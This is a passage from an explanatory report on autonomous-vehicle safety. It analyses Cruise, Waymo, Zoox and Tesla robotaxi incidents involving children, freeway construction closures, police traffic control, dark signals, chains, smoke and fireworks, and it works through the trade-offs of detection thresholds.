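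The fines were a small part of the damage the crash did to Cruise. Its chief executive and several senior managers left, according to Cruise, and in December 2023 the company cut its workforce by 24 percent. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business a year later.

### A child behind a parked car

A robotaxi may detect someone too late because something blocks its sensors' view. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before contact. If this is accurate, the car detected the child about as early as its line of sight allowed.

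Waymo also claimed, based on a computer model of human reactions, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour. The difference greatly affects injuries, because a car at 14 miles an hour has more than five times the energy it has at 6. But the comparison only covers how quickly the driver responds once the child appears. A careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with. NHTSA noted that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, all reasons to expect a child to run out.

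Even a slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Under firm braking, a car needs about half a metre to lose its last 6 miles an hour. If the Waymo car had approached at 16 miles an hour instead of 17 and reacted just as fast, it would probably have stopped just short of a child who appeared at the same distance. This calculation from Waymo's own speed figures is rough, but it shows that the choice of speed mattered at least as much as the quick reaction. When a car detects an SUV, it can allow for the possibility that a child is hidden behind it.

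NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is right to ask this, because the 14-mile-an-hour figure doesn't show whether it was. The NTSB also opened an investigation.

### The toddler in Noe Valley

In another case involving a small child, the family and Waymo disagree about what the car did. On the morning of August 28, 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing Sanchez Street in San Francisco's Noe Valley with her father. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler* (Maxwell, 2026) relays both accounts from the San Francisco Chronicle.

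The father said a Waymo car had been waiting at a nearby stop sign and began moving into the intersection just as his daughter stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller and put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He believed she could easily have been killed. Waymo said its car had stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it, and that its sensors had detected both of them.

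The father also thought that the car had detected them, since it displayed a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to find out whether it would stop. So this was probably not a missed detection. The two sides disagree about whether the car stopped before or after he stepped in. With half a second for computing and brake response and the same firm braking, a car at 10 miles an hour needs a little under 4 metres (about 13 feet) to stop, so a car moving slowly away from a stop sign could have stopped within 13 feet in either account. Time-stamped video and sensor logs would show which account is right.

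Even if Waymo is right, the father's reaction was reasonable, because he could not tell what the car would do next. A driver could have reassured him with a nod or a raised hand. Waymo said it was still working on how its cars signal their movements to people nearby.

### Who is harder to detect

Children are a particular worry because they are small and move unpredictably. In November 2023, a month after the Cruise crash, The Intercept published Biddle's *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children*, which described the company's internal safety documents. According to them, Cruise's cars might not take extra care around children, and the company lacked data on behaviour such as a child suddenly leaving an adult's side. Staff simulated encounters with children and could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit one. In a physical test, a car detected a toddler-sized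 dummy but still struck it with a wing mirror at 28 miles an hour.

Cruise replied that it had the lowest tolerance for any risk of contact with children, and that its cars had never hit a child on the road. It had estimated that a collision with a child might occur once in 300 million miles, and said it had since improved on this. But Quinn Emanuel noted that Cruise's whole fleet had driven only a little over five million miles by the October crash. A clean record over that distance would be likely even if the true risk were ten times higher than Cruise's estimate, so the estimate rested almost entirely on the company's simulations and assumptions.

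Academic researchers have looked for similar weaknesses in detectors that anyone can download. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images in which they had labelled people's apparent age, gender and skin tone. The share of people the detectors missed was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. This may be because a child is smaller and so fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance.

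The evidence on skin tone is less consistent. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) tested detectors on a public collection of US driving images. Accuracy was about five percentage points lower on average for people with darker skin, and neither time of day nor pedestrians being partly hidden explained the gap. An early version of the study by Li and colleagues found a gap of about 7.5 points, but the revised version emphasizes age.

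These results come from detectors tested on individual camera images, so they do not measure the performance of Waymo's, Zoox's or Tesla's systems, which follow people over time and learn from each company's own data. Waymo and Zoox also use lidar, which measures shape and distance and should be much less affected by skin tone. Lidar may not remove the disadvantage for children, because a smaller body also returns fewer laser points. The companies could settle both questions by publishing their own miss rates by age, skin tone and distance.

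The best-known example involving wheelchair users comes from Jutta Treviranus, who directs a research centre on inclusive design in Toronto. She tested driving models in simulation with a friend who moves her wheelchair backward with her feet, and the models ran her over. After developers retrained them on more images of wheelchair users, the models ran her over with greater confidence, presumably because most people in the new images moved forward. This anecdote can't establish how often such failures happen, but it illustrates why adding more examples of a group may not help its least typical members.

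People lying on the road are even harder to detect, because a low body returns few lidar points and can disappear from view as the car gets close. According to Cruise's recall, the defect could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". A detector with an excellent average score on standing adults could still have failed in the case of the woman at 5th and Market.

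## Signs, road closures and officers directing traffic

A robotaxi rarely has trouble locating a sign, but its software also has to work out what the sign requires. The car can detect a sign, read every word on it and still do the wrong thing. Avoiding a pedestrian, by contrast, mainly requires knowing where she is and where she is heading.

### What it takes to read a sign

When a robotaxi approaching a freeway exit at 65 miles an hour detects an orange "ramp closed" board, its software must work out whether the board applies to the car. The board may refer to a second exit just beyond the first, apply only to trucks or only at night, or have been left behind after the work finished. Stop signs raise the same problem. A camera may record much the same image of a stop sign on a post at a junction, which every driver who reaches it must obey, and one on the back of a maintenance truck, which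 applies to nobody.

The software must also decide whether the board overrides the stored map, which shows the ramp as open. The map is nearly always right about this, so many reported closures can be false even if the software rarely makes mistakes. In an invented example, one ramp in 1,000 is closed, and the software detects every real closure sign but also reports a closure at one open ramp in 1,000. Over a million ramps, it would report 1,000 real closures and 999 false ones, so a report would be right only about half the time. If the software also looks for cones across the ramp, and wrongly reports them at one open ramp in 100, only about 10 false closures would pass both checks. This calculation assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated, but it shows why software should combine signs with cones, barriers and flashing lights.

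After reading a board that announces a ramp closure, the car has to keep the closure in memory, because it may pass the board well before it reaches the ramp. At 65 miles an hour, it covers 300 metres in about ten seconds. A temporary speed limit can apply for miles, and drivers sometimes have to infer that it has ended when they see no more cones.

A row of cones slanting across a lane means that the lane is closing, but only the row as a whole conveys this. Along a closed freeway lane, cones can stand tens of metres apart, so a car fits easily between them. Software that treated cones only as objects to avoid hitting could drive through a gap into the closed lane.

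### Closed ramps and coned-off lanes

Waymo's cars misinterpreted both signs and cones in spring 2026. On April 11, one drove past ramp-closure signs into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 five more did the same. A company committee that reviews safety problems began meeting the next day. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures.

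On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into freeway lanes with active construction. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on June 8 Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall (26E035). It covered the 3,871 vehicles that Waymo identified as capable of driving on freeways without a human.

The Phoenix closures were planned, which makes those six entries look especially avoidable. An operator that obtains the road agency's schedule can mark a ramp as closed on the map before any car reaches it, so the cars do not need to recognise the sign. But crews sometimes start late or close a different lane, and closures after a crash are not scheduled, so the cars still need to be able to recognise closures themselves.

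Waymo's June filing doesn't include the number of closures its cars handled correctly, so the failure rate can't be calculated from it. Thirteen entries would be a poor result out of a hundred closures and a much better one out of ten thousand, though still worrying where people are working on the road.

### Failing to recognise a closure, or giving it too little priority

Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to software that had failed to recognise the construction zone "and/or" had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The first is a perception failure and the second is a planning error, though the two can look identical on the road.

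Many planners choose between possible paths by adding up penalties for what could go wrong on each, so a car may enter a closed lane if perception underestimates the chance that it is closed. In a simplified example, staying in the current lane would bring the car uncomfortably close to a merging truck, at a penalty of 20. Moving into the next lane carries no penalty if that lane is open and a penalty of 100 if it is closed, so the planner multiplies 100 by the probability that it is closed. If perception fails to recognise a closure and puts that probability at 5 percent, the expected penalty is only 5 and the car moves into the closed lane.

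Now suppose the perception system correctly calculates a 90 percent probability that the lane is closed, but engineers have set the penalty for entering a closed lane at 20 instead of 100. The expected penalty is 18, which is less than the penalty of 20 for the alternative, so the car enters the lane. Training the perception system on more images of cones would not prevent this. Waymo's real planner is far more complicated, but an investigator would still need the probabilities that the software calculated at the time to distinguish a perception failure from a wrongly set penalty.

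A passenger's account from May is consistent with either explanation. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding home from San Mateo to San Francisco when their Waymo drove through a freeway construction zone and police chased it. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he described lanes merging and traffic converging from all sides. "There were lights going on. Police in the distance, and it sped up," he said. The car eventually left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood. The software may have selected an empty coned-off lane as the safest space away from the merging traffic, or it may simply have treated the lane as open.

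The remedy addressed both explanations. In an amended filing of July 2, Waymo described software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that the car may be inside one. Slowing down limits the harm when the other two changes fail. On the earlier assumptions about stopping distances, a car needs about 75 metres to stop from 65 miles an hour but only about 39 from 45. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. The company had mentioned only general improvements in its original filing of June 17, so the amendment is much more informative about what it thought had gone wrong.

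### Eleven more closures

Waymo began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and every affected car had the new software by June 29. Rivers, citing the filing for recall 26E086, reports that the problem occurred again in the autumn, with Waymo's cars involved in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9.

In the best-documented of these cases, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The California DMV says this happened on November 5, Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways six days later.

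Waymo said that none of the 11 events caused a collision or an injury, but this is weak reassurance with so few events. Even if one in five such events led to a collision, there would be roughly a 9 percent chance (0.8^11) of seeing no collisions in 11. The events were also not independent, so the sample is even less informative.

Across the spring and autumn, Waymo reported 24 events of this kind. Five occurred on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Including the three cars near Burlingame, which fall within the period of the other eight, 18 of the 24 happened on four days. The cars run the same software, so they tend to repeat each other's mistakes, as they did with the towed pickup in Phoenix. Staff who notice the first entry can mark the lane as closed on every other car's map. The June filing does not give the times between entries, so it is unclear whether Waymo's staff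 had a chance to do this.

Waymo's explanation in November was vaguer than the one in June. The company described "unusual circumstances" in which a car may enter a closed freeway lane and continue driving in it, The Straits Times reports. This leaves unclear whether the car fails to recognize the closure or gives it too low a priority, but it adds another fault, which is that the car may not leave the lane, or at least stop, once inside. Waymo was still working on a software fix in late November. Until one is ready, it is keeping driverless cars off freeways, which protects road workers but does not correct the underlying faults. The company has continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

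### A closure made of moving police cars

On November 6, the day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car came to a closure with no signs or cones. The California Highway Patrol (CHP) was running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris. In a traffic break, one or more patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, which stops anyone from passing and opens a gap ahead. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that the first one he drove up to in California confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

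The Waymo car tried to pass a California Highway Patrol (CHP) traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes video from another vehicle that shows the car edging toward an opening beside the patrol cars and then hesitating. It briefly drove on the shoulder. An officer swerved a cruiser into the gap, and the Waymo car fell back into line. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the CHP told NBC Bay Area several officers had used their vehicles to block the car.

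The software had almost certainly detected the patrol cars, because the car steered around them. It probably treated them as slow vehicles and tried to pass, as it should with almost any other slow vehicle. To respond correctly, it had to recognise that the patrol cars' movements and lights closed the whole road, including the parts that looked empty. The car may have hesitated because the software partly recognised this, or only because the gap was narrow.

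The June remedy may not have applied on Interstate 280, where there were debris and police but no construction zone. It included a better response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo said this improvement worked when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

The attempt was dangerous even though nobody was hurt. People clearing debris rely on the road behind them staying empty, and a car that slips past the patrol would reach them when they expect no traffic. Hogan notes that a single officer sometimes holds back six lanes, so there may not be a second cruiser to close the gap. The CHP said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, so the officers apparently had to block the car physically.

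### The officer behind the traffic

Waymo's other November recall, 26E087, followed a crash on May 8, 2026, at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it stopped at the line. Passing cross traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection seemed clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* gives this account from Waymo's filing.

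Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a Waymo report, probably about the same crash, although the exact day is redacted. The report describes a collision in Austin, Texas, at 10:01 on a May morning. An officer directed a passenger car into the intersection, the Waymo car slowed to yield, and the front corners of the two cars collided. The listed speed is 8 miles an hour. Nobody reported an injury, but both cars had to be towed.

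In that report, Waymo wrote that its car had stopped and then proceeded once cross traffic cleared, but did not mention that an officer had signalled the car to stop or that the car had lost sight of the officer. Without those facts, the crash looks like an ordinary misjudgement at a busy intersection. If the two documents describe the same crash, only the recall filing gives the cause.

The car had lost sight of the officer and also could not see the vehicle behind the obstruction, so part of the intersection that "seemed" clear was unobserved. Even with no memory of the officer, the car could have allowed for hidden traffic and crept forward until it had a better view. The crash would not have happened if the car had either kept track of the officer or allowed for traffic behind the obstruction.

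Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on November 6. It filed the recall on November 19. TecnoAndroid attributes part of the delay to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

### How a car remembers what it cannot detect

When an object disappears from view, tracking software can keep a record of its last position and speed and estimate the uncertainty in both. At each update, the software moves the expected position forward and widens the uncertainty. An officer walking at 1.4 metres per second could be up to 7 metres from the last known position after five seconds. If a new detection falls within the area of uncertainty, the software can link it to the old record. If no match appears for long enough, it deletes the record.

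The software needs to keep a record of the officer's instruction as well as of the officer. A system that interpreted the officer's posture afresh in every update would lose the instruction as soon as the officer was hidden, even if it still had a good estimate of where the officer was standing. A safer design would store "told to stop by an officer" as a separate fact and clear it only after a specific event, such as the officer waving the car on. It is unclear from the published accounts of the May crash whether Waymo's software lost track of the officer, the instruction or both.

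It is difficult to decide how long a robotaxi should assume that an officer it can no longer see is still there. If the officer gets into a patrol car and leaves while a truck blocks the view, a robotaxi that never drops the assumption will wait at the line indefinitely, although remote staff could release it after looking at the video. But a system that drops the assumption after a fixed number of seconds will fail whenever passing traffic blocks the view for slightly longer than that.

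A robotaxi should also remember some things longer than others. The Cruise car that hit a bus in 2023 relied too heavily on its estimate of the bus's hidden front section, which could slow down at any moment. An instruction to stop, however, stays in force until someone changes it. Waymo's cars have had related trouble with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes them stopping correctly and then moving off before the bus had retracted its stop arm.

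A robotaxi also has to decide whom to obey. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer directs it onto a freeway where it may not drive. A uniform is useful evidence, but construction workers and volunteers at public events also direct traffic, often in similar high-visibility vests. If the car obeyed everyone who waved, any passer-by could send it through a red light. A cautious policy could have the car stop for almost anyone but require much stronger evidence of authority before it breaks a normal traffic rule.

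### Altered signs

Memory also affects how easily someone could mislead a car with an altered sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested sign recognition in cars on sale to the public. Attacks from earlier academic research worked reliably against some functions in some cars, but overall they succeeded much less often than that research had suggested. The researchers attribute part of the difference to memory, because many commercial systems store a sign once they have detected it. These were driver-assistance features, so the results do not measure how a robotaxi would respond. A robotaxi with a detailed map has further protection if a permanent stop sign becomes unreadable, since the map can still include the sign. The map helps less with a false temporary sign, because it does not include real temporary signs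 either.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

Traffic signals can also stop working. On December 20, 2025, an outage cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across much of the city. Driverless cars stopped at the dead signals and in the middle of intersections, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Drivers in California must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop, and Waymo said afterwards that its software was designed to do this. By Waymo's count, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes requested confirmation from remote assistance staff before crossing. So many cars did this at once that a backlog formed, and some of them blocked traffic while they waited for a reply.

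When a single traffic signal appears dark, it is reasonable for a robotaxi to request confirmation from a person. The lamps may be off, or glare may have kept the camera from detecting a lit one, and a car that treats a red light as an all-way stop could drive into crossing traffic. A person looking at the video can often tell which in seconds, but during a power cut the same uncertainty arises at hundreds of intersections at once.

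Waymo did not say what share of the 7,000 crossings led to a request. Even a modest share, such as one in four, would have meant 1,750 requests within several hours in one city. Waymo's larger, statewide California fleet made about 1,760 stops for remote assistance on an average day between July and September 2026, based on the CPUC total given earlier.

Once cars request help faster than staff can answer, waiting times grow quickly. If staff can answer 30 requests a minute and 40 arrive, the queue grows by 10 every minute and reaches 300 cars after half an hour. The next car would wait ten minutes, even though each reply takes no longer than before. Each stationary car also blocks other traffic, which may create more situations that need a person's help.

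Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. This should improve perception as well as shorten the queue of requests for help. A single dark signal might be a camera error, but if the car has data showing that the neighbourhood has lost power, a dead lamp is by far the likeliest explanation. The information would help less in an unforeseen failure, because the cars would again have to request help at the same time.

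Stanford CIS argues that the classification of a Waymo car depends on what it does while it waits for remote assistance. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 system can handle everything within its operating domain without a person ready to take over, while a level 3 system depends on one. In the centre's analysis, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop while it waits belongs in level 4, but one that pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3. When a power cut in San Francisco put traffic signals out, some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, which is hard to reconcile with level 4 on that reading. About a year earlier, in late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency planning for automated transport, including "break-the-glass plans".

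## Unusual objects and false alarms

A citywide power cut belongs to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are 1,000 such kinds and that a robotaxi encounters each one every 10 million miles on average. It would then encounter one of them every 10,000 miles on average, and a fleet driving 6 million miles a week would have about 600 such encounters a week.

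Test driving reveals rare objects slowly. If there are 1,000 kinds of unusual object and a company's cars meet each kind once every 10 million miles on average, the chance of not meeting a particular kind in 10 million miles is about 37 percent (1/*e*). About 370 kinds would therefore remain unseen after that distance, and about 50 after 30 million miles. Some real situations are far rarer than this, so the software will always encounter objects on the road that it did not encounter in training.

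### Why a detector can be confidently wrong

Engineers train a detector on labelled examples of pedestrians, cars, bicycles and other common objects. Researchers call an input unlike those examples "out of distribution". A chain hung across a driveway or a person in a carnival costume may be such an input.

Many classifiers divide 100 percent among a fixed list of classes. The network calculates a score for each class, and the software raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Scores of 6 for "vehicle", 1 for "bicycle" and 0 for "pedestrian" give a 99.1 percent probability of a vehicle. This percentage depends only on the differences between the scores, so it does not measure how closely the object resembles anything in the training data. A strange object with exaggerated vehicle-like features, such as a very large, flat, shiny surface, might double all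 three scores. That would raise the probability of "vehicle" to 99.995 percent, although this object is less like a real vehicle than the first one.

Engineers can add an "other" class for objects that fit no other category, but they cannot collect examples of things that nobody has thought of. The class also gives the planner little information. Uber's test car in Tempe labelled the pedestrian "other" and treated her as stationary. A detector may also report nothing when an object resembles none of its classes, and then the planner receives no warning.

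### Detecting an obstacle without naming it

A car can avoid an object without knowing what it is. In class-free obstacle detection, software divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each contains something solid. Suppose that probability starts at 1 percent, and that a lidar echo is ten times as likely from a solid cell as from an empty one. One echo raises the probability to about 9 percent, a second to 50 percent and a third to 91 percent. Pulses that pass through the cell without an echo lower the probability.

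Using lidar hits and misses to estimate the odds that a cell of space is solid works well for a sofa in the road and badly for a chain. If a lidar's beams are a tenth of a degree apart, the gaps between them are about 7 centimetres at a distance of 40 metres, which is wider than most chains. Suppose four pulses miss the chain for every one that hits it, and each miss halves the odds that the cell is solid. The hit multiplies the odds by 10 and the misses divide them by 16, so the estimated odds of an obstacle fall with every scan. Engineers could give the misses less weight, but then raindrops and dust would produce more false obstacles.

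Waymo's cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers at least 16 times between December 2022 and December 2024, without injuring anyone. NHTSA cited seven of the collisions when it opened an evaluation in May 2024, and Waymo later reported nine more. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, Waymo attributed the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded. That wording covers both perception and planning, and the cause field is marked "NR", as it is in the filing on the utility pole.

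The wording suggests the cars usually detected something. A gate is much easier to detect than a chain, but it may be open on one trip and shut on the next, and a map can show the road behind it as drivable. The software then has to determine from the sensor data that a route it has used before is blocked.

Waymo had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA intervened. The company began installing the final software on November 7, 2024, and finished on December 26. The last listed collision happened during this rollout, on December 11, and Waymo did not specify which version the car was running. Waymo claimed that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions but gave no rate before or after it. It also did not report how many chains and gates its cars had stopped for, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from the 16 collisions.

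Class-free detection also fails on hazards with no height. Lidar measures freshly poured concrete as a flat surface level with the road, like the dry lane beside it. A camera may pick up a difference in colour or shine, but wet asphalt can look similar. The car therefore depends on the cones or boards the crew has put around the concrete. Floodwater poses a similar problem because its surface gives little indication of its depth.

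### Smoke, and sensors that disagree

Engineers can identify some false alarms by looking for disagreement between sensors. A solid object should usually show up in several of them, so if lidar returns a dense cluster of points where radar detects nothing, the cluster may be steam or exhaust. This check prevents many needless stops, but disagreement alone does not show which sensor is right. Dry wood and plastic reflect radar weakly, so a wooden barrier could produce a similar mismatch. The sensors can also agree and all be wrong, for example when an object is too small or too far away for any of them to detect.

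Smoke is particularly difficult because a robotaxi can identify it correctly and still make a bad decision. A car can drive through smoke without damage, but there may be firefighters, hoses or a parked fire engine behind it.

On June 20, 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The incident happened in Las Vegas, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), first responders had not put out cones when the car entered the scene. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote employee, and the responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes.

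Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke", and left the field for the cause blank. The late, hard braking suggests that the car detected something only once it was close, but Zoox did not identify it in the filing. A car whose sensors cannot detect objects through smoke should slow down before entering it, as it should at a blind bend, whether or not its software recognises a fire.

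In the first version of the filing, on July 8, Zoox promised a software update and described an interim measure to keep its cars away from active fires. It released the update on July 15, 25 days after the incident. Zoox reviewed its records and found no other event of this kind. This is weak evidence that the problem was rare, because the recall covered only 105 vehicles and the software had been on the road for two months.

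### Novelty scores and lit fireworks

A novelty score estimates how far an input is from the training data. One method converts each object into an embedding and measures its distance from the embeddings of the training examples. Another runs several separately trained networks on the same input and measures how much their outputs differ. If the score is high, the car can slow down or request remote assistance.

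A novelty score does not measure danger. An ordinary bus with an unfamiliar advertisement may get a high score. A chain across a driveway may get a low one, because a network that has learned to ignore thin lines produces nearly the same embedding whether or not the chain is there. A high score also gives the planner no information about whether the object is soft, heavy or explosive.

On July 4, 2026, at least two Waymo cars in San Francisco drove over lit fireworks. Rose Peterson, a passenger in one of them, told KNTV that a man was setting off a firework in the middle of a four-way stop when her car began to move, Boston 25 News reports. In the video published with Fox News' *Waymo drives through exploding firework in San Francisco*, someone appears to wave for the car to stop.

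The car may have missed the firework, which is small and low, or detected it and treated it as debris that would fit under the car. It may also have waited for the man to step back and then treated the intersection as clear. A human driver would understand that someone who lights an object on the ground and backs away expects it to go off. If the car had stopped for the person waving, it would not have needed to recognise the firework.

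Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that Peterson's car was undamaged. Peterson told the New York Times that the car smelled as if it were on fire and stalled at the next intersection, according to Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. Waymo confirmed that the other car, which was empty, caught fire, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Waymo Robotaxis Face New Scrutiny After Fourth of July* (2026). The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) gives the location as Connecticut Street. Waymo said it was reviewing the incidents.

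### Posts and animals

The Tesla robotaxi that drove through plastic posts in Austin may have detected them. It hesitated before hitting them, which would be odd if its software had found a clear path. The software may have been unable to determine whether the posts were there, or it may have detected them and calculated that they would bend. TechRadar notes that it is unclear whether a remote operator authorised the manoeuvre. If one did, the main error may have been human. Video of the incident appeared shortly after Tesla's head of AI told investors that the service had a record of "zero notable incidents".

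Even if the software was right that the posts would bend, the car should have stayed out. Plastic posts often mark space for pedestrians, so driving through them may endanger people even if it doesn't damage the car.

In May 2023 a Waymo car hit and killed a small dog in San Francisco (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*). A small dog is low to the ground, moves fast and can come out from under a parked car, so even a good detector may have very little time. Once the software has detected an animal, it must also decide how hard to brake. A dog may stop in the lane, but a pigeon will usually fly off, and if the car brakes hard for every pigeon, a driver behind may run into it.

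### Braking for nothing

Some of the best evidence of harm from needless braking comes from the companies' test drivers. In 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* counts at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving at Waymo and Zoox over 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains.

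Eleven of the injuries in 2025 were to drivers employed by Transdev, a contractor that supplies Waymo's test drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*. One driver in Phoenix could not work for more than 150 days after a car braked for no known reason. In at least two other cases, the car braked hard without a clear cause, which is consistent with a false detection but does not prove one. Zoox drivers described cars braking for nonexistent road debris. In July 2026, drivers told TechCrunch that Zoox's test cars were still braking too hard.

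These records do not give a rate of false detections. Some of the Zoox stops happened because the driving software shut down, which is a different fault. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that many of the cars were modified test vehicles, such as Toyota Highlanders, and may have been running software that was not ready for passengers. Engadget notes that the agency requires companies to report only some injuries, so the true number of injuries may be higher. Waymo pointed to the tens of millions of miles it has driven with human operators. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were few relative to the millions of miles its test fleet had covered.

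Hard braking also puts people behind the car at risk. In March 2025, Zoox recalled 258 vehicles over unexpected hard braking after two motorcyclists were injured when they ran into the back of its cars (Claims Journal, 2025). NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, lists four crashes in all. One of the two faults that Zoox corrected made the car overreact to a real cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk, so not all of the hard braking came from false detections.

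A planner can also stop a car needlessly when perception is working perfectly. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, tested three versions of the planning software in Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems. According to UC Irvine, cardboard boxes and bicycles at the side of the road, out of the way, made simulated cars stop permanently on empty roads and at intersections. A better detector would not have helped, because the planner already had the objects' positions and was too cautious about them. The researchers did not test Waymo's, Zoox's or Tesla's software, so the study does not show how common this fault is in robotaxis.

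### Setting the threshold

A detector usually produces a probability, and engineers choose the threshold above which the car brakes. A lower threshold catches more real obstacles but also causes more needless stops. In an example with invented figures, a fleet drives 6 million miles a week and meets one real chain per 100,000 miles, or 60 a week. It also passes ten harmless shapes per mile, such as shadows, steam and drifting bags, or 60 million a week.

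| Threshold | Chains caught | Harmless shapes that trigger braking | Chains missed per week | Needless stops per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.001% | 6 | 600 |
| Middle | 99% | 0.01% | 0.6 | 6,000 |
| Low | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.06 | 60,000 |

At the middle threshold, the detector mistakes only one harmless shape in 10,000 for a chain. But harmless shapes outnumber chains by a million to one, so about 99 of every 100 stops are needless.

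Each reduction in the threshold adds more needless stops per collision prevented than the one before. Lowering it from high to middle prevents 5.4 collisions with chains a week and adds 5,400 needless stops, or 1,000 per collision prevented. Lowering it from middle to low prevents only 0.54 more collisions a week and adds 54,000 needless stops, or 100,000 per collision prevented.

The best setting depends on how often a needless stop causes a crash. If one in 10,000 leads to a rear-end collision, the middle threshold produces about 1.2 collisions a week, counting both kinds, and the other two produce about 6 each. If only one in a million does, the low threshold is best, with about 0.12 a week. This count treats all collisions as equally bad, but hitting a chain at walking pace is usually much less serious than a motorcyclist running into the back of a car, and hitting a person would be worse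 than either. Engineers therefore have reason to set different thresholds for different objects and speeds.

A car can also respond in stages, easing off the accelerator at the low threshold and braking hard only if a closer look confirms the obstacle. If the second check dismisses 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 99 percent of the real chains, the fleet makes 600 hard stops a week and misses about 0.66 chains. That is a tenth of the hard stops at the middle threshold, with almost the same number of misses. The car needs enough distance for the second look, so this helps little when a dog runs out from under a parked van.

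### Whether these are "edge cases"

Entrepreneur defines an "edge case" as a situation so unusual that nobody thought to program the car for it, and attributes the term to Waymo without quoting the company. On July 8, 2026, the same day as Zoox's first smoke filing, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to developers of driverless systems that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" (NHTSA, 2026). He described a "clear pattern" of cars that drove into active scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones.

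Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a limit in what a system can do even when nothing has broken. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, also notes the contrast between that phrase and a rare edge case. The distinction matters because a company can present an edge case as bad luck but has to fix an insufficiency. Morrison told developers to focus resources on the problem immediately and to present their solutions at meetings by the end of July.

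A fleet meets rare events far more often than a single driver does. If a car passed an emergency scene once every 5,000 miles, a figure invented for illustration, one driver might meet two or three a year, but a fleet driving 6 million miles a week would meet 1,200 a week. The other hazards were also foreseeable. Waymo was already working on chains before NHTSA asked about them, the posts in Austin had stood there for more than two years, and people light fireworks in the street every Fourth of July. An operator can prepare for that date by keeping cars away from crowded streets or slowing them down, even if its software cannot recognise a firework.

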